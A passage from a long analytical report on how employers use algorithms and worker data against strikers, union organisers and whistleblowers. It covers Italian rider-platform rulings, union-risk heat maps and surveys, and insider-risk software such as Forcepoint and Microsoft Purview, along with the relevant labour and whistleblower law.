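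Judge Fabio Montalto compared that method to going to the workplace and refusing to work, and a no-show to staying at home during a strike. Both are lawful, and a company can't choose between them for the strikers. He set no minimum size for the disadvantage. When Foodinho said that sessions seldom filled up, he answered that an infrequent disadvantage is still a disadvantage. He also found that the delivery count and the peak-hours measure discriminated on grounds such as age and disability, and that the peak-hours measure also discriminated on religious grounds, since Jews who keep the Sabbath had fewer peak hours open to them.

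The unions lost one claim, that Foodinho discriminated geographically by allowing eight failed attempts at its facial-recognition check in Palermo and eighteen in L'Aquila. Montalto reasoned that riders in different cities do not compete with each other, and that the company had set the limits in response to illegal transfers of accounts. But Foodinho had named no business need for the score. Montalto ordered the company to pay the unions 40,000 euros and, after consulting them, to draw up a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination.

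In June 2021, Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho 2.6 million euros and told it to check that its booking and order-assignment algorithms did not discriminate, as reported in Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). It fined the company another 5 million euros in November 2024, the same month the EU published its Platform Work Directive. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), the authority objected among other things to the excellence score as automated processing that significantly affected riders' work. Foodinho must also prevent discriminatory uses of reputation mechanisms based on customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). Data-protection law let the authority inspect the company's systems itself, which the Bologna judge never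 had the chance to do.

### From a published rule to a learned score

The Bologna unions won without statistics because the link between striking and losing rank was visible in Deliveroo's published terms. Documenting it still took some work. NIdiL CGIL describes how Prisco kept a notebook of orders, waiting times, scores and penalties for months, and collected screenshots from other riders. The link would be much harder to prove if the score were learned from data. A model trained to predict missed sessions might lower riders' scores for a combination of message patterns and past cancellations that strikers tend to share, and riders would find no explanation of that connection on a website.

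The legal principles would still apply. An employer could not defend such a model by saying that it contains no reference to strikes, or that nobody meant to penalise strikers. But without a published rule, the claimants would probably need to compare strikers' scores with those of similar riders to raise a presumption of discrimination.

Disclosure could supply some of the evidence. De Petris (2024), commenting on the Palermo judgment, considers transparency rights central to effective protection against algorithmic discrimination. According to NIdiL CGIL, another Palermo judge ordered Foodinho in June 2023 to give unions the main parameters of its automated systems, their weights and any potential discriminatory impact, and rejected trade secrecy as an excuse. A list of weights is informative for a four-part score, but if a model had thousands of interacting parameters, the unions would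 also need to test how it scores people.

Neither judgment settles what happens when a company offers a good justification. Deliveroo relied on the riders' self-employment and Foodinho on the interests of other riders. A platform would have a stronger argument if it had figures showing that its model prevented unstaffed sessions. A court would then have to ask whether a less harmful model could prevent them nearly as well.

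The judges also point towards different remedies. Zompì's reasoning suggests that Deliveroo could have kept its ranking if riders had been able to excuse an absence by proving a protected reason. Montalto thought that letting riders declare a reason was not enough, because strikers do not have to announce themselves. His view is safer for scores learned from data, because a record of declared reasons would identify strikers, and a later model could be trained on it. Deliveroo's own change stopped the statistics from affecting booking and did not require riders to explain their absences.

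## How do employers use worker data to predict and resist union organising?

Some employers have bought software or hired consultants to learn a great deal about their staff, including which of them might support a union. Deliveroo, by contrast, told the Bologna court that it did not want to know why riders missed their sessions. Much of the public evidence of this profiling comes from documents that reached journalists between 2020 and 2022. They usually show what data went into a system, but less often what managers did with the results.

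### Predicting where a union might form

Whole Foods, Amazon's American supermarket chain, used a heat map to predict which of its stores might unionise. Business Insider revealed the map in April 2020, after seeing documents about it and speaking to at least five people who knew of it. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, which summarises that report, the map gave each of the chain's 510 stores a risk score based on more than two dozen metrics, including staff turnover, racial diversity, employee "loyalty", calls to the human-resources tip line and distance to a union office. The map also tracked local unemployment and the share of families living in poverty.

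According to a note on the Whole Foods map, its purpose was to identify "stores at risk of unionisation" early so that the company could send resources there. Computer Weekly could not establish what those resources were. Whole Foods told Business Insider that an "overwhelming majority" of its staff preferred a direct relationship with the company to union representation, and that its open-door policy let it respond quickly to their needs. OneZero, an online technology magazine, cites a June 2020 Vox story about a similar map of Amazon's own workforce, based partly on survey answers and the date of the last pay rise.

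The Whole Foods map scored stores, so it could work without identifying individual union supporters, but it could still affect how safe employees felt about complaining. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2020), five US senators objected to the company's use, in its scores, of calls to an "anonymous" tip line meant to be safe for whistleblowers, and asked it to keep even the caller's store confidential. Their objection seems right, because an employee who reports a blocked fire exit may raise her store's risk score.

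Such a map can be useful to an employer even if most of its warnings are wrong. Suppose 10 of the 510 stores will have a union drive this year, and the map marks 50 stores in red, including 8 of those 10. Then 42 of the 50 warnings are false, but the company can concentrate on about a tenth of its stores and miss only two campaigns. Each false alarm uses little more than some management time. Computer Weekly gives no figures on how accurate the real map was.

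Employers can also buy this kind of prediction. OneZero's *Companies Are Using Employee Survey Data to Predict — and Squash — Union Organizing* describes the "union vulnerability index" of Perceptyx, a company that runs staff surveys for large employers. The index draws on 12 million survey responses from earlier clients. An employer can pick a group of staff, such as everyone under one manager, and see what percentage are likely to favour a union. Perceptyx uses answers about whether managers treat people with respect, pay is fair and staff feel able to raise concerns, so the survey need not mention unions. It can add other data, such as sales, productivity and ethnicity. Brett Wells, its director of people analytics, said that a typical client supplies hundreds of data points for every employee who completes a survey.

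OneZero describes predictions about groups, but HR Brew's *How companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives* (2021) reports that vendors like Perceptyx can produce a vulnerability score for each employee. Wells played down the index, calling it "the cherry on top" for some clients. A co-founder of WorkTango, another survey company that offers union prediction, said the feature was not among the top five or ten reasons clients chose the product.

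Aaron Crews, then head of data analytics at the employment law firm Littler Mendelson, was working on a similar tool and doubted that there was enough good data to make one accurate. Union elections are rare. Bronfenbrenner (2022), in *Testimony before the United States House Committee on Education and Labor*, counts 1,013 nationwide in 2021, with about 51,000 eligible voters. Most companies therefore have few elections of their own to learn from, and because the ballot is secret, no company can check a prediction about an individual against that person's vote. Nevertheless, Frerick and colleagues, citing the labour scholar John Logan, report that Littler has used union-vulnerability heat maps.

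### Rating individual voters

In January 2021, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published details of a leaked spreadsheet with entries on 83 workers at two hospitals near Seattle. The workers, employed by Conifer Health Solutions and mostly in patient registration, were about to vote on a union. IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers avoid unions, had collected information on their personalities, ethnicity, family backgrounds, finances, health, disciplinary records and union activity. One entry described a single mother whose rent had gone up and who could not afford union dues.

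The consultants rated each worker from one (most pro-union) to five (most pro-company). Workers rated one had recruited for the union, signed a petition or joined a picket, so that rating was largely a record of protected activity. The consultants had to guess more about people in the middle, whom they hoped to win over. They suggested talking to some workers about union dues and to others about seniority.

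Managers and consultants supplied the observations, including notes on how workers behaved in compulsory anti-union meetings, and software seems to have done little more than chart the ratings. A consultant who had worked for IRI told Motherboard that this kind of internal polling was standard in the industry. At least one other consultancy worked on the same campaign.

The ratings predicted that 58 per cent of the workers would support the union. The NLRB's *Conifer Revenue Cycle Solutions, LLC d/b/a Conifer Health Solutions* (2019) records that the union won by 32 votes to 26 at the larger hospital, in Tacoma. The NLRB's record for the smaller hospital, in Enumclaw, shows a win by 11 to 4. Across both hospitals, the union won 43 of 73 votes, or 59 per cent. This is close to the prediction, but it is a poor test of the individual ratings because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.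 If the consultants had mistaken ten supporters for opponents and ten opponents for supporters, they would have predicted the same total.

IRI did not respond to Motherboard's requests for comment, and the article includes no answer from Conifer. Google, which had hired IRI in 2019, denied that it or its consultants had collected personal data on its staff or ranked them by how likely they were to join a union. Motherboard had no evidence that IRI had collected such data at Google.

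Unions also keep lists of supporters and map relationships within a workplace. The organiser Jane McAlevey told Motherboard that the difference is that workers volunteer this information. That is probably too generous to unions, since a worker who describes a colleague's views does so without the colleague's consent. But unlike an employer, a union can't cut the shifts of someone it decides is an opponent.

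Frerick and colleagues report that US employers spend roughly $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms to keep unions out. One Iowa hospital spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on consultants. They argue that these costs give employers good reason to use the worker data they already hold instead.

### Monitoring what workers write

Vice's *Internal Slacks Show HelloFresh Is Controlling Talk of Unionization* draws on internal messages from the meal-kit company HelloFresh in autumn 2021, when workers at two of its warehouses were preparing for a union vote. Staff used Falcon, a social-media marketing tool, to track posts about the union on Twitter and Instagram. In one week they counted 136 tweets, retweets and mentions, 54 of them from the union, Unite Here. A social-media strategist asked colleagues to flag any posts by people who said they were employees, and customer-service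 agents marked tweets about the union as spam.

HelloFresh replied that it used its official accounts to handle comments properly, that it had a duty to correct misinformation, and that it respected its employees' right to vote for or against a union. Vice does not report that HelloFresh disciplined anyone over a flagged post, but a company that wanted to do so would have had a list of names to start from.

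Amazon considered going further and blocking workers' messages before anyone could read them. In April 2022 The Intercept reported on a leaked plan for an internal chat app for workers. According to Frerick and colleagues' account of that report, an automated filter would have flagged and blocked messages containing certain words, including "union", "grievance", "pay raise" and "compensation". The filter would presumably also have blocked unrelated messages, such as one about a credit union. It would have made it hard for workers to compare their wages, which is protected activity. This was only a plan, so it is not evidence that Amazon blocked any workers' messages.

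### Turning ordinary work software against a campaign

Employers can also use systems that they installed for other purposes. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, look for recurring examples in three recent American campaigns, at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They collected 142 documents, including press reports, workers' accounts, academic studies and labour-board filings, and sorted the uses of technology they found into four tactics:

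| Tactic | What the employer does | Instances at Amazon | Instances at Starbucks | Instances at Boston University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Tracks workers or predicts what they will do | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Spacing | Keeps workers from talking to each other | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Screaming | Floods workers with anti-union messages | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Scabbing | Replaces the labour of union members or strikers | 9 | 5 | 5 |

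Labour-board documents confirmed that Starbucks' media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on posts about the union. Amazon workers said managers used the company's monitoring systems to move suspected organisers away from their colleagues. During a strike in 2024, Amazon said it could shift orders to other sites.

Boston University paid graduate workers only if they completed a weekly online form stating that they had worked. The university needed to know who was on strike so it could withhold their pay, but the form also gave management a weekly record of how strong the strike was in each department. The university had first planned to have academic advisers and administrators report the strikers. Reiber and colleagues point out that the online form removed the chance that an adviser who sympathised with the strike would "forget" to report someone.

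The study is good evidence that these tactics recur in very different workplaces. It can't show how common they are, because Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which journalists and scholars had already reported that technology played a significant role. They also dropped a fifth tactic, stalling, because it appeared meaningfully only at Amazon. Several of the authors have been active in labour organising. Reiber took part in the Boston University campaign and wrote or is quoted in some of the documents in the sample.

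A more serious weakness is that Reiber and colleagues did not search for employers' statements. They say these often contradict workers' accounts, and argue that leaving them out gives a more accurate picture. But readers most need both accounts when they conflict, especially about purpose. Amazon introduced its system for keeping workers apart during the pandemic, when employers had a medical reason to do so. Determining whether managers also used it against organisers requires evidence about particular decisions, including the company's explanation of them.

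The sociologist Teke Wiggin studied one of the Amazon campaigns in more depth, at a warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted against a union in 2021 and again in 2022. Wiggin's *Weaponizing the Workplace*, published in February 2025, describes two ways Amazon used the systems that direct and discipline warehouse workers. Boguslaw (2025) explains in The American Prospect that the company used workplace devices to send anti-union messages and to ask questions that workers believed were meant to gauge their sympathies. During compulsory meetings about the union, staff also scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. One worker in Wiggin's study, quoted by Reiber and colleagues, said that anti-union messages arrived in the middle of the night.

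Wiggin calls the second tactic "algorithmic slack-cutting", in which Amazon quickly made conditions more humane so that workers would feel better about their jobs. Reiber and colleagues cite a probable example from the study. An automated system had been turning down workers' requests for accommodations they needed, and Amazon later had people review the requests instead. If Wiggin is right, an employer can use algorithmic management against a union by relaxing it as well as by tightening it. This would be hard to detect in the data because it would look like, and in a sense be, an improvement in working conditions.

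An Amazon spokesperson responded to the study's claims in The Register, according to Northwestern University's *Teke Wiggin in The American Prospect, The Register, and ASA Podcast* (2025).

### The employers' reasons

Employers usually justify monitoring with reasons unrelated to unions. Frerick and colleagues list safety, security, preventing theft, customer satisfaction, measuring performance accurately and reducing staff turnover. Many of these reasons are genuine. A warehouse operator has to know where its stock is, and a scanner that tracks parcels inevitably also tracks the person holding it. But a good reason for collecting data does not justify every later use of it, and managers can turn to the same records once a union campaign begins.

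Defenders of union prediction say that it helps employers fix problems early. An adviser quoted by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, said a "union vulnerability audit" is meant to identify the locations or departments most likely to have complaints, so that the employer can focus its resources there. Another adviser suggested considering a pay rise if the audit finds wages below the local average. Crews told OneZero that a company could act when staff were merely unhappy, before they concluded that a union was the answer.

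Workers who get a pay rise this way are better off, at least for the moment. But the index measures how likely people are to unionise, not how badly the company treats them. Two stores may have equally low wages, but only the one near a union office will have a high score. An employer that uses the map to decide where to spend money will spend it there and may leave the other store as it is.

Employers may also campaign openly against a union, and knowing what worries staff makes a campaign more effective. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, lists data analytics, employee surveys and anti-union heat maps among currently lawful tactics, although a particular use of them may still break labour law. Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, told OneZero that the legal question about such surveys is "what they do with it".

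### How common is surveillance during union campaigns?

The most widely quoted figures come from Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, who found that employers used surveillance in 14 per cent of union elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32 per cent between 2016 and mid-2021. These figures cover surveillance of every kind, although Frerick and colleagues at one point describe the increase as a rise in electronic surveillance. Employers used electronic tools such as key cards, ID badges, phone apps and GPS in 11 per cent of the later elections.

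Bronfenbrenner drew a random sample of 753 elections, found contact details for the union's lead organiser in 610 of them, and received 286 completed surveys, a response rate of 47 per cent. The results were preliminary when she presented them to Congress in September 2022. Organisers can only report the surveillance they know about, so she thinks the figures greatly undercount it. Overcounting is also possible, since an organiser in a bitter campaign may suspect surveillance that isn't there.

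The size of the increase is also uncertain, because Bronfenbrenner gives no earlier figures for cameras, social media or electronic tools. If the earlier survey did not ask about them separately, some of the rise may come from the extra questions, since people tend to report more when a survey names more examples. But many harsher tactics became less common over the same period. Employers dismissed union activists in 14 per cent of elections, down from 34 per cent. Bronfenbrenner attributes the general decline to unions moving into industries where employers resist less, which makes the rise in surveillance more striking.

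Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found, using surveys of workers, that more than two-thirds of US workers experience some form of electronic monitoring. Frerick and colleagues add that the burden falls disproportionately on workers of colour. The surveys miss monitoring that workers don't notice. They measure everyday monitoring at work, whether or not anyone is organising, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how many employers monitor workers to defeat a union.

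### Does it change election results?

Bronfenbrenner's survey also recorded who won. The following figures are for all elections from 2016 to mid-2021:

| What the employer did | Share of elections | Union win rate when the employer did this | Union win rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any surveillance | 32% | 59% | 73% |
| Watched workers with cameras | 18% | 65% | 69% |
| Monitored workers' social media | 13% | 63% | 69% |
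| Used electronic tools such as badges, apps or GPS | 11% | 61% | 69% |
| Hired a management consultant | 65% | 60% | 85% |
| Held compulsory anti-union meetings | 75% | 61% | 90% |
| Sent e-mails to workers | 38% | 72% | 67% |

Unions won less often when employers used surveillance, but surveillance may not be the reason, because employers that monitor workers also tend to do other things to defeat the union, such as hiring consultants and holding compulsory meetings. Similarly, unions won more often when employers sent e-mails, but the e-mails are unlikely to have persuaded people to vote for the union. Perhaps employers that rely on e-mail are more often offices and non-profits, where unions tend to do well.

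A fairer comparison leaves out elections in which the employer did not campaign. Among the rest, unions won 56 per cent of elections with surveillance and 68 per cent of those without it. The sample included about 250 such elections. Treating them as a simple random sample gives the 12-point gap a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The evidence on electronic tools is weaker still, because it comes from about 31 elections and the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points.

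Individual campaigns don't settle whether using worker data helps employers defeat unions either. HelloFresh won both votes, by 166 to 91 in Aurora, Colorado, according to Grocery Dive (2021), and by 289 to 198 in Richmond, California, according to the NLRB's *Grocery Delivery E-Services USA, Inc. d/b/a HelloFresh* (2021). But it also hired consultants and held compulsory meetings, so the social-media tracking may have made no difference. Conifer's consultants apparently knew a great deal about the voters, but their client still lost. Amazon won in Bessemer in 2021 by 1,798 votes to 738, but a year later workers at its Staten Island warehouse won union recognition. Reiber and colleagues report that the Starbucks union had grown to about 550 stores, even though the company had been tracking posts about it.

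Election results may not capture the effect of prediction. Reiber and colleagues are not surprised that Amazon rarely faces a union election, since it can identify sites at risk and act before organisers have built support. They don't show that this is why elections are rare, and workers may stay out of unions for many other reasons. But the Whole Foods map was meant to find stores before a campaign took hold, and if it worked, there would have been no election to study. Bronfenbrenner's sample would not include a store where managers raised wages as soon as the map turned red, or transferred the only organiser to another branch.

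## Why do systems built to catch insider threats also flag whistleblowers?

Someone who plans to report her employer for breaking the law usually collects evidence first. She searches for documents, opens files she rarely uses and copies some of them. A colleague who wants to sell trade secrets does much the same. Insider-risk systems rely heavily on logs of these actions to score staff, and the logs don't show what a person intends to do with the copies. At least one vendor has also sold a model designed to detect whistleblowers.

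*Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024), a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, examines the manuals, training videos and marketing of several software vendors. Most of the study concerns Microsoft and Forcepoint, a US security company. The vendors' documents show which features employers can switch on, but Christl acknowledges that they leave largely unclear how employers use the software.

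### From a log entry to an investigation

An insider-risk system starts by collecting records from across the organisation. Forcepoint's software could take in emails, chats, phone calls, web searches, file activity, print logs and door-badge swipes, as well as performance reviews from the personnel system. A companion product recorded keystrokes and video of the screen.

The software then works out what is normal and looks for departures from it. Forcepoint's manual describes how its software extracts features from each record, such as how late at night something happened, and gives each value a probability based on the other values in the data. Activity that a person does consistently does not count as unusual, according to another Forcepoint manual. A thief whose job involves heavy downloading is therefore less likely to be flagged than an honest employee who needs a lot of documents once.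 Copying them gradually may not help her either, because Microsoft's software also looks for small amounts of copying that add up over time.

Forcepoint's design combines features into models, models into scenarios such as "data exfiltration", and scenarios into a single risk score for each person. Security staff see a list of employees ranked by score. Customers can adjust the formula. Everfox's *EverShield Behavioral Analytics* (2025), a datasheet from the company that now appears to sell this software, gives the example of changing how much a cloud upload or weekend activity counts.

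Some policies in Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management evaluate an employee's activity only after a trigger, such as a personnel event, or when someone adds the employee manually. For the "Data leaks by risky users" template, Microsoft lists the triggers as a poor performance review, a performance improvement notice, a change in job level, or messages that may contain threatening, harassing or discriminatory language. Another template uses a resignation or termination date. Microsoft acknowledges that most people don't respond maliciously to such setbacks, but it calls the personnel data "disgruntlement indicators" in its list of prerequisites.

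These triggers are a particular problem for whistleblowers. Suppose an employee complains to her manager about falsified records, and he retaliates with a poor review. The review makes the system start scoring her, although the manager never opened the system and may not know that his review had this effect. If she then copies 40 files to prove her complaint, her score may rise, while the same policy would not score a colleague with a good review who copied the same files.

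Microsoft's software creates an alert when activity matches a policy. A reviewer can dismiss the alert or open a case, which collects a timeline of the person's activity and the related files and emails. The case may end with a reminder about company rules or go to the legal department for a wider search. Christl describes a demonstration case with a risk score of 91 out of 100. Over several months, the employee had copied, shared and printed files, emailed outsiders and used "offensive language". The case file also showed a recent resignation date.

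People who decide pay or promotion can also see a security score. Microsoft has customers acknowledge that administrators can calculate insights into a user's "behavior, character, or performance" and make them available to others.

### What preparing a report looks like in the logs

The aircraft mechanic from the start of this report wants to show the aviation regulator that her company has skipped inspections more than once. The models below come from Forcepoint's manual. Their match with her actions is an illustration, since nobody has published the results of testing them on actions like hers.

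| What the mechanic does | Her reason | Model that might pick it up |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the records of other aircraft | To see whether there is a pattern | Data Reconnaissance |
| Opens files on several shared drives she seldom uses | To find the original records | File Operations, File Share Cardinality |
| Gathers copies in one folder | To keep the evidence in order | Internal Data Movement |
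| Emails copies to her lawyer | To get advice, and in case the company deletes the originals | Email Data Movement |
| Stops chatting with colleagues | To avoid giving herself away | Recipient Cardinality |
| Suggests talking on a private phone | To keep the conversation confidential | Oversight Evasion |
| Contacts a reporter after the regulator does nothing | To make the danger public | Whistleblowing |

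Her first complaint to her manager might count too. Forcepoint's standard keyword list for "negative sentiment" included the word "disappointed".

Other vendors look for similar signs. Splunk's *Print, Leak, Repeat* lists logins at odd hours, a jump in copying to USB drives, bulk printing and transfers to a personal email account. It places insider threats "where everyday work and malicious intent overlap", which is also where whistleblowers gather evidence.

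The clearest difference between the mechanic and a thief is that she sends the documents to a lawyer or a regulator, while a thief sends them to a competitor. But a system meant to prevent theft has to raise the alarm before the files leave, when the logs may not yet show where they are going. She could leave fewer traces by telling the regulator where to find the records instead of copying them, but the company might destroy them first.

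### When whistleblowing is itself the target

Forcepoint's Whistleblowing model looks for someone who is "in contact with media domains" and appears willing to leak company information. The manual files it under "Illicit Workplace Behavior", next to espionage and attempts to deceive a polygraph. It offers no way to distinguish an unlawful leak from a lawful disclosure. Christl also found a 2017 Forcepoint presentation that listed threats to a company, including "internal activists", meaning employees who leak information to journalists, and the disgruntled employee who had a "huge fight with the boss".

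Forcepoint sold its government security business, now called Everfox, in late 2023. Everfox's 2025 datasheet still lists an "Illicit Behavior" model and the use of performance reviews and public records, but it doesn't mention whistleblowing. This is weak evidence that the whistleblowing model has been removed, because a datasheet from Forcepoint (2019) didn't mention whistleblowing either, describing illicit behaviour as insider trading, espionage and similar offences, and the manuals from 2021 onward included the model. No template on Microsoft's current list targets whistleblowers by name.

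A claim that HireRight, a background-check company, built a tool to predict whistleblowing appears to have no traceable source. In 2020 HireRight announced a partnership with Fama, whose software searches public posts for behaviour such as bigotry and harassment rather than predicting whistleblowing.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Even a system with no model of whistleblowing can flag more whistleblowers than thieves, because thieves are rare. In a hypothetical organisation with 20,000 staff, 10 are stealing data and 100 are gathering evidence for a lawful report. The system flags 80 per cent of the thieves (8 people), 40 per cent of those gathering evidence (40 people), and 1 per cent of everyone else (about 199 people).

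| Group | Staff | Flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data thieves | 10 | 8 | 3% |
| People gathering evidence | 100 | 40 | 16% |
| Everyone else | 19,890 | 199 | 81% |
| Total | 20,000 | 247 | 100% |

The system flags five future whistleblowers for every thief, and a person gathering evidence is 40 times as likely as an ordinary colleague to be flagged.

Investigation can make this worse. Most of the 199 ordinary employees flagged will have a simple explanation, such as a new laptop or a deadline. The people gathering evidence copied the files deliberately and may not want to say why. If investigators clear 90 per cent of the ordinary staff, a quarter of the evidence-gatherers and none of the thieves, 58 people remain under suspicion. Thirty of them, or just over half, are preparing a lawful report. A better anomaly detector has a similar effect. If it cut false alarms among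 ordinary staff to 0.1 per cent, 40 of the 68 people flagged would be evidence-gatherers.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on how many people are gathering evidence. If there were 10 instead of 100, they would make up about 2 per cent of the flags. The 1 per cent rate for ordinary staff is close to what vendors show customers, though. In a Microsoft demonstration that Christl describes, a scan of 23,000 employees found that 1.3 per cent, about 300 people, had carried out "potential data leak activities".

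Lawful reporting is not rare in absolute terms. The Government Accountability Office (2020), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 5,794 complaints to six intelligence inspectors general in two years, which led to 960 investigations. But one person can file several complaints, and many complaints don't require copying documents, so the count doesn't show how many people's logs would look suspicious.

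### The US government's insider-threat programme

The US government made this kind of monitoring compulsory after Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified and sensitive documents to WikiLeaks. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires agencies with access to classified information to run insider-threat programmes. A November 2012 White House policy added 26 minimum standards. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) says agencies must monitor user activity on all national security systems, and that the task force has drawn on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies.

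The order forbids agencies to use the programme to identify whistleblowers or prevent them from making lawful disclosures. In January 2016, 22 advocacy groups complained to the inspector general of the intelligence community that officials were ignoring the distinction between whistleblowers and insider threats. Their letter, POGO's *22 Organizations Ask the IC IG to Investigate Insider Threat Program* (2016), pointed out that this part of the order had no enforcement mechanism. It described an internal training session that put Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency (NSA) whistleblower, in the same category of insider threat as the gunmen who attacked Fort Hood and the Washington Navy Yard. The official who gave the session reportedly defined insider threats to include anyone who damaged an organisation's reputation by exposing inside information.

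The groups asked the inspector general to find out whether agencies had used the programme to target whistleblowers. In their letter, they showed how some officials taught the subject, but they named nobody the monitoring had caught. The programme was also far from finished. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it had missed several milestones by late 2015, while the Pentagon was piloting continuous evaluation (automated checks between formal security reviews) on about 100,000 people.

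In an earlier, better-documented case, CIA security told the inspector general in March 2014 that it had obtained emails between his director of whistleblowing and congressional staff after an inquiry prompted by routine counterintelligence monitoring. According to the inspector general's memo, quoted in The Hill, most of the emails concerned pending or developing whistleblower complaints, and CIA security put excerpts into a report. The memos stayed classified until late 2018. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) confirmed that routine monitoring had accessed whistleblower-related communications.

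Charles McCullough, the inspector general in 2014, considered the monitoring "lawful and justified for CI purposes", but worried about its "chilling effect" on whistleblowing. *Whistleblowers* (Eddington, 2018) argues that it was probably illegal. The argument is weak because the provision it cites punishes officials who prevent contact with Congress and, by Eddington's own account, became law nine months after the memos. McCullough's position is more troubling for whistleblowers because, if he was right, ordinary monitoring exposed their complaints without anyone breaking the law.

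These people used official channels. Section 416 of Title 5 of the US Code, for instance, lets NSA staff and contractors who intend to tell Congress about an urgent concern take it to the Defense Department's inspector general. Emailing that office is lawful, but it creates a record on a monitored computer.

### How whistleblower law applies to a score

When a whistleblower loses her job after a high score, the legal dispute is mostly about why she lost it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies. An employee has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The federal law that protects the mechanic uses the same test.

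In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower does not have to prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS later dismissed him. The ruling helps people who lose their jobs because of a risk score, since the manager who acts on the score may bear them no grudge. Union cases, by contrast, usually depend on the employer's motive.

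The employee still has to prove a causal link. In February 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial for Murray because the trial judge had told jurors that it was enough if his report "tended to affect" the dismissal in any way. Under that reasoning, an employee needs evidence that her own report contributed to her dismissal, for example because the report led to the poor review that triggered the scoring. Evidence that her employer's model tends to penalise whistleblowers is not enough by itself.

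The employer will probably answer that it dismissed her for copying files and would have dismissed anyone who did so. That defence looks weak if some of the 199 ordinary employees in the example copied similar files and got only a reminder, but strong if the company dismissed them all.

The whistleblower also has to show that her employer knew or suspected she had reported something. A manager who saw only a score can plausibly deny this, but if the score came from a model called "Whistleblowing", it is a record of the suspicion.

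Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, applies even before any retaliation. It forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. The SEC has mostly used it against restrictive agreements, such as those that led J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $18 million in January 2024. A company that blocked emails to the SEC, or threatened to investigate staff for sending them, would probably break the rule. Silent logging is a harder case, because people who don't know about it can still write to the SEC.

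The EU's whistleblower directive makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a person shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the detriment was retaliation unless the employer proves it had duly justified grounds. An employer that can't explain how its software reached a score will struggle to prove this. The directive also shields her from liability for obtaining the information she reported, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. US law has no equally clear rule, and courts tend to ask whether it was reasonable for her to copy the information.

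Legal protection may come too late for the 40 flagged people in the example, who are still gathering evidence. The EU presumption requires a report, so an employer that acts quickly enough may never face it. Some US laws apply earlier. The aviation statute, for example, also covers an employee who is "about to provide" information, if the employer knows of it. Protection is also uneven for contact with the press, which Forcepoint's model is designed to detect. The EU directive covers public disclosure under certain conditions, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action. In the US, however, an appeals court held in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper.

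These statutes may not protect staff at AI companies if the danger they want to report breaks no existing law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety and of security lapses that could let someone steal an AI system. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current congressional term ends in January 2027.

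### The case for monitoring, and what safeguards can do

Employers have strong reasons to monitor. In *Lessons Learned from Snowden's former NSA boss*, Bay (2020) points out that insiders have both access and knowledge, and can do great damage if they become disgruntled. Bay supervised Edward Snowden, the contractor who took a vast number of secret NSA documents in 2013. One serious theft can cost far more than reviewing 247 alerts. Hospitals must also stop staff from browsing their neighbours' medical records, and Christl accepts that the law requires some such protection.

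An employer can't exempt everyone who claims to be a whistleblower, because a thief could file a complaint as cover. Some leaks are also illegal. Many people regard Edward Snowden as a whistleblower, but US law does not protect giving classified documents to journalists, as he did.

Vendors offer several safeguards, which Christl could judge only from documentation. Microsoft replaces names with pseudonyms such as "AnonyIS8-978" by default for some roles. This makes it harder for a reviewer to pursue a personal grudge, but it doesn't change who gets flagged. Authorised staff can still see the names, and employers can turn the feature off. Even when the name is hidden, the activity may identify the person, for example if she is the only night-shift mechanic who works on the aircraft whose files she opened.

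Microsoft also lets employers divide the work, so that one group sees alerts, another reads the contents of files and messages, and a third sets the policies. But it offers a single group with access to almost everything, and recommends this as the easiest way to get started. An audit log, which employers can't disable, records what the investigators do. Christl thinks such logs could prevent misuse, especially if employee representatives can read them.

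A reviewer from outside management could do more. Suppose an ombudsman sees the 247 flags first and holds back 36 of the 40 evidence-gatherers and, mistakenly, two of the eight thieves. The security department would then receive flags for six thieves and four evidence-gatherers, instead of eight and 40. However, it would miss two thieves, and the ombudsman would know the names of 36 people planning to report the organisation. The 2014 emails show the danger of this, since they belonged to the official responsible for protecting whistleblowers. The task force's guide recommends that whistleblower-protection officials join the working group that designs an agency's programme, which is useful but does not give them a say over individual alerts.

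Registering whistleblowers so that investigators leave them alone would create the same kind of list. In remarks quoted by the blog emptywheel, Grassley called making whistleblowers "register" for protection alarming. He also said that FBI officials walked out of a briefing after about ten minutes rather than discuss what their insider-threat programme meant for whistleblowers.

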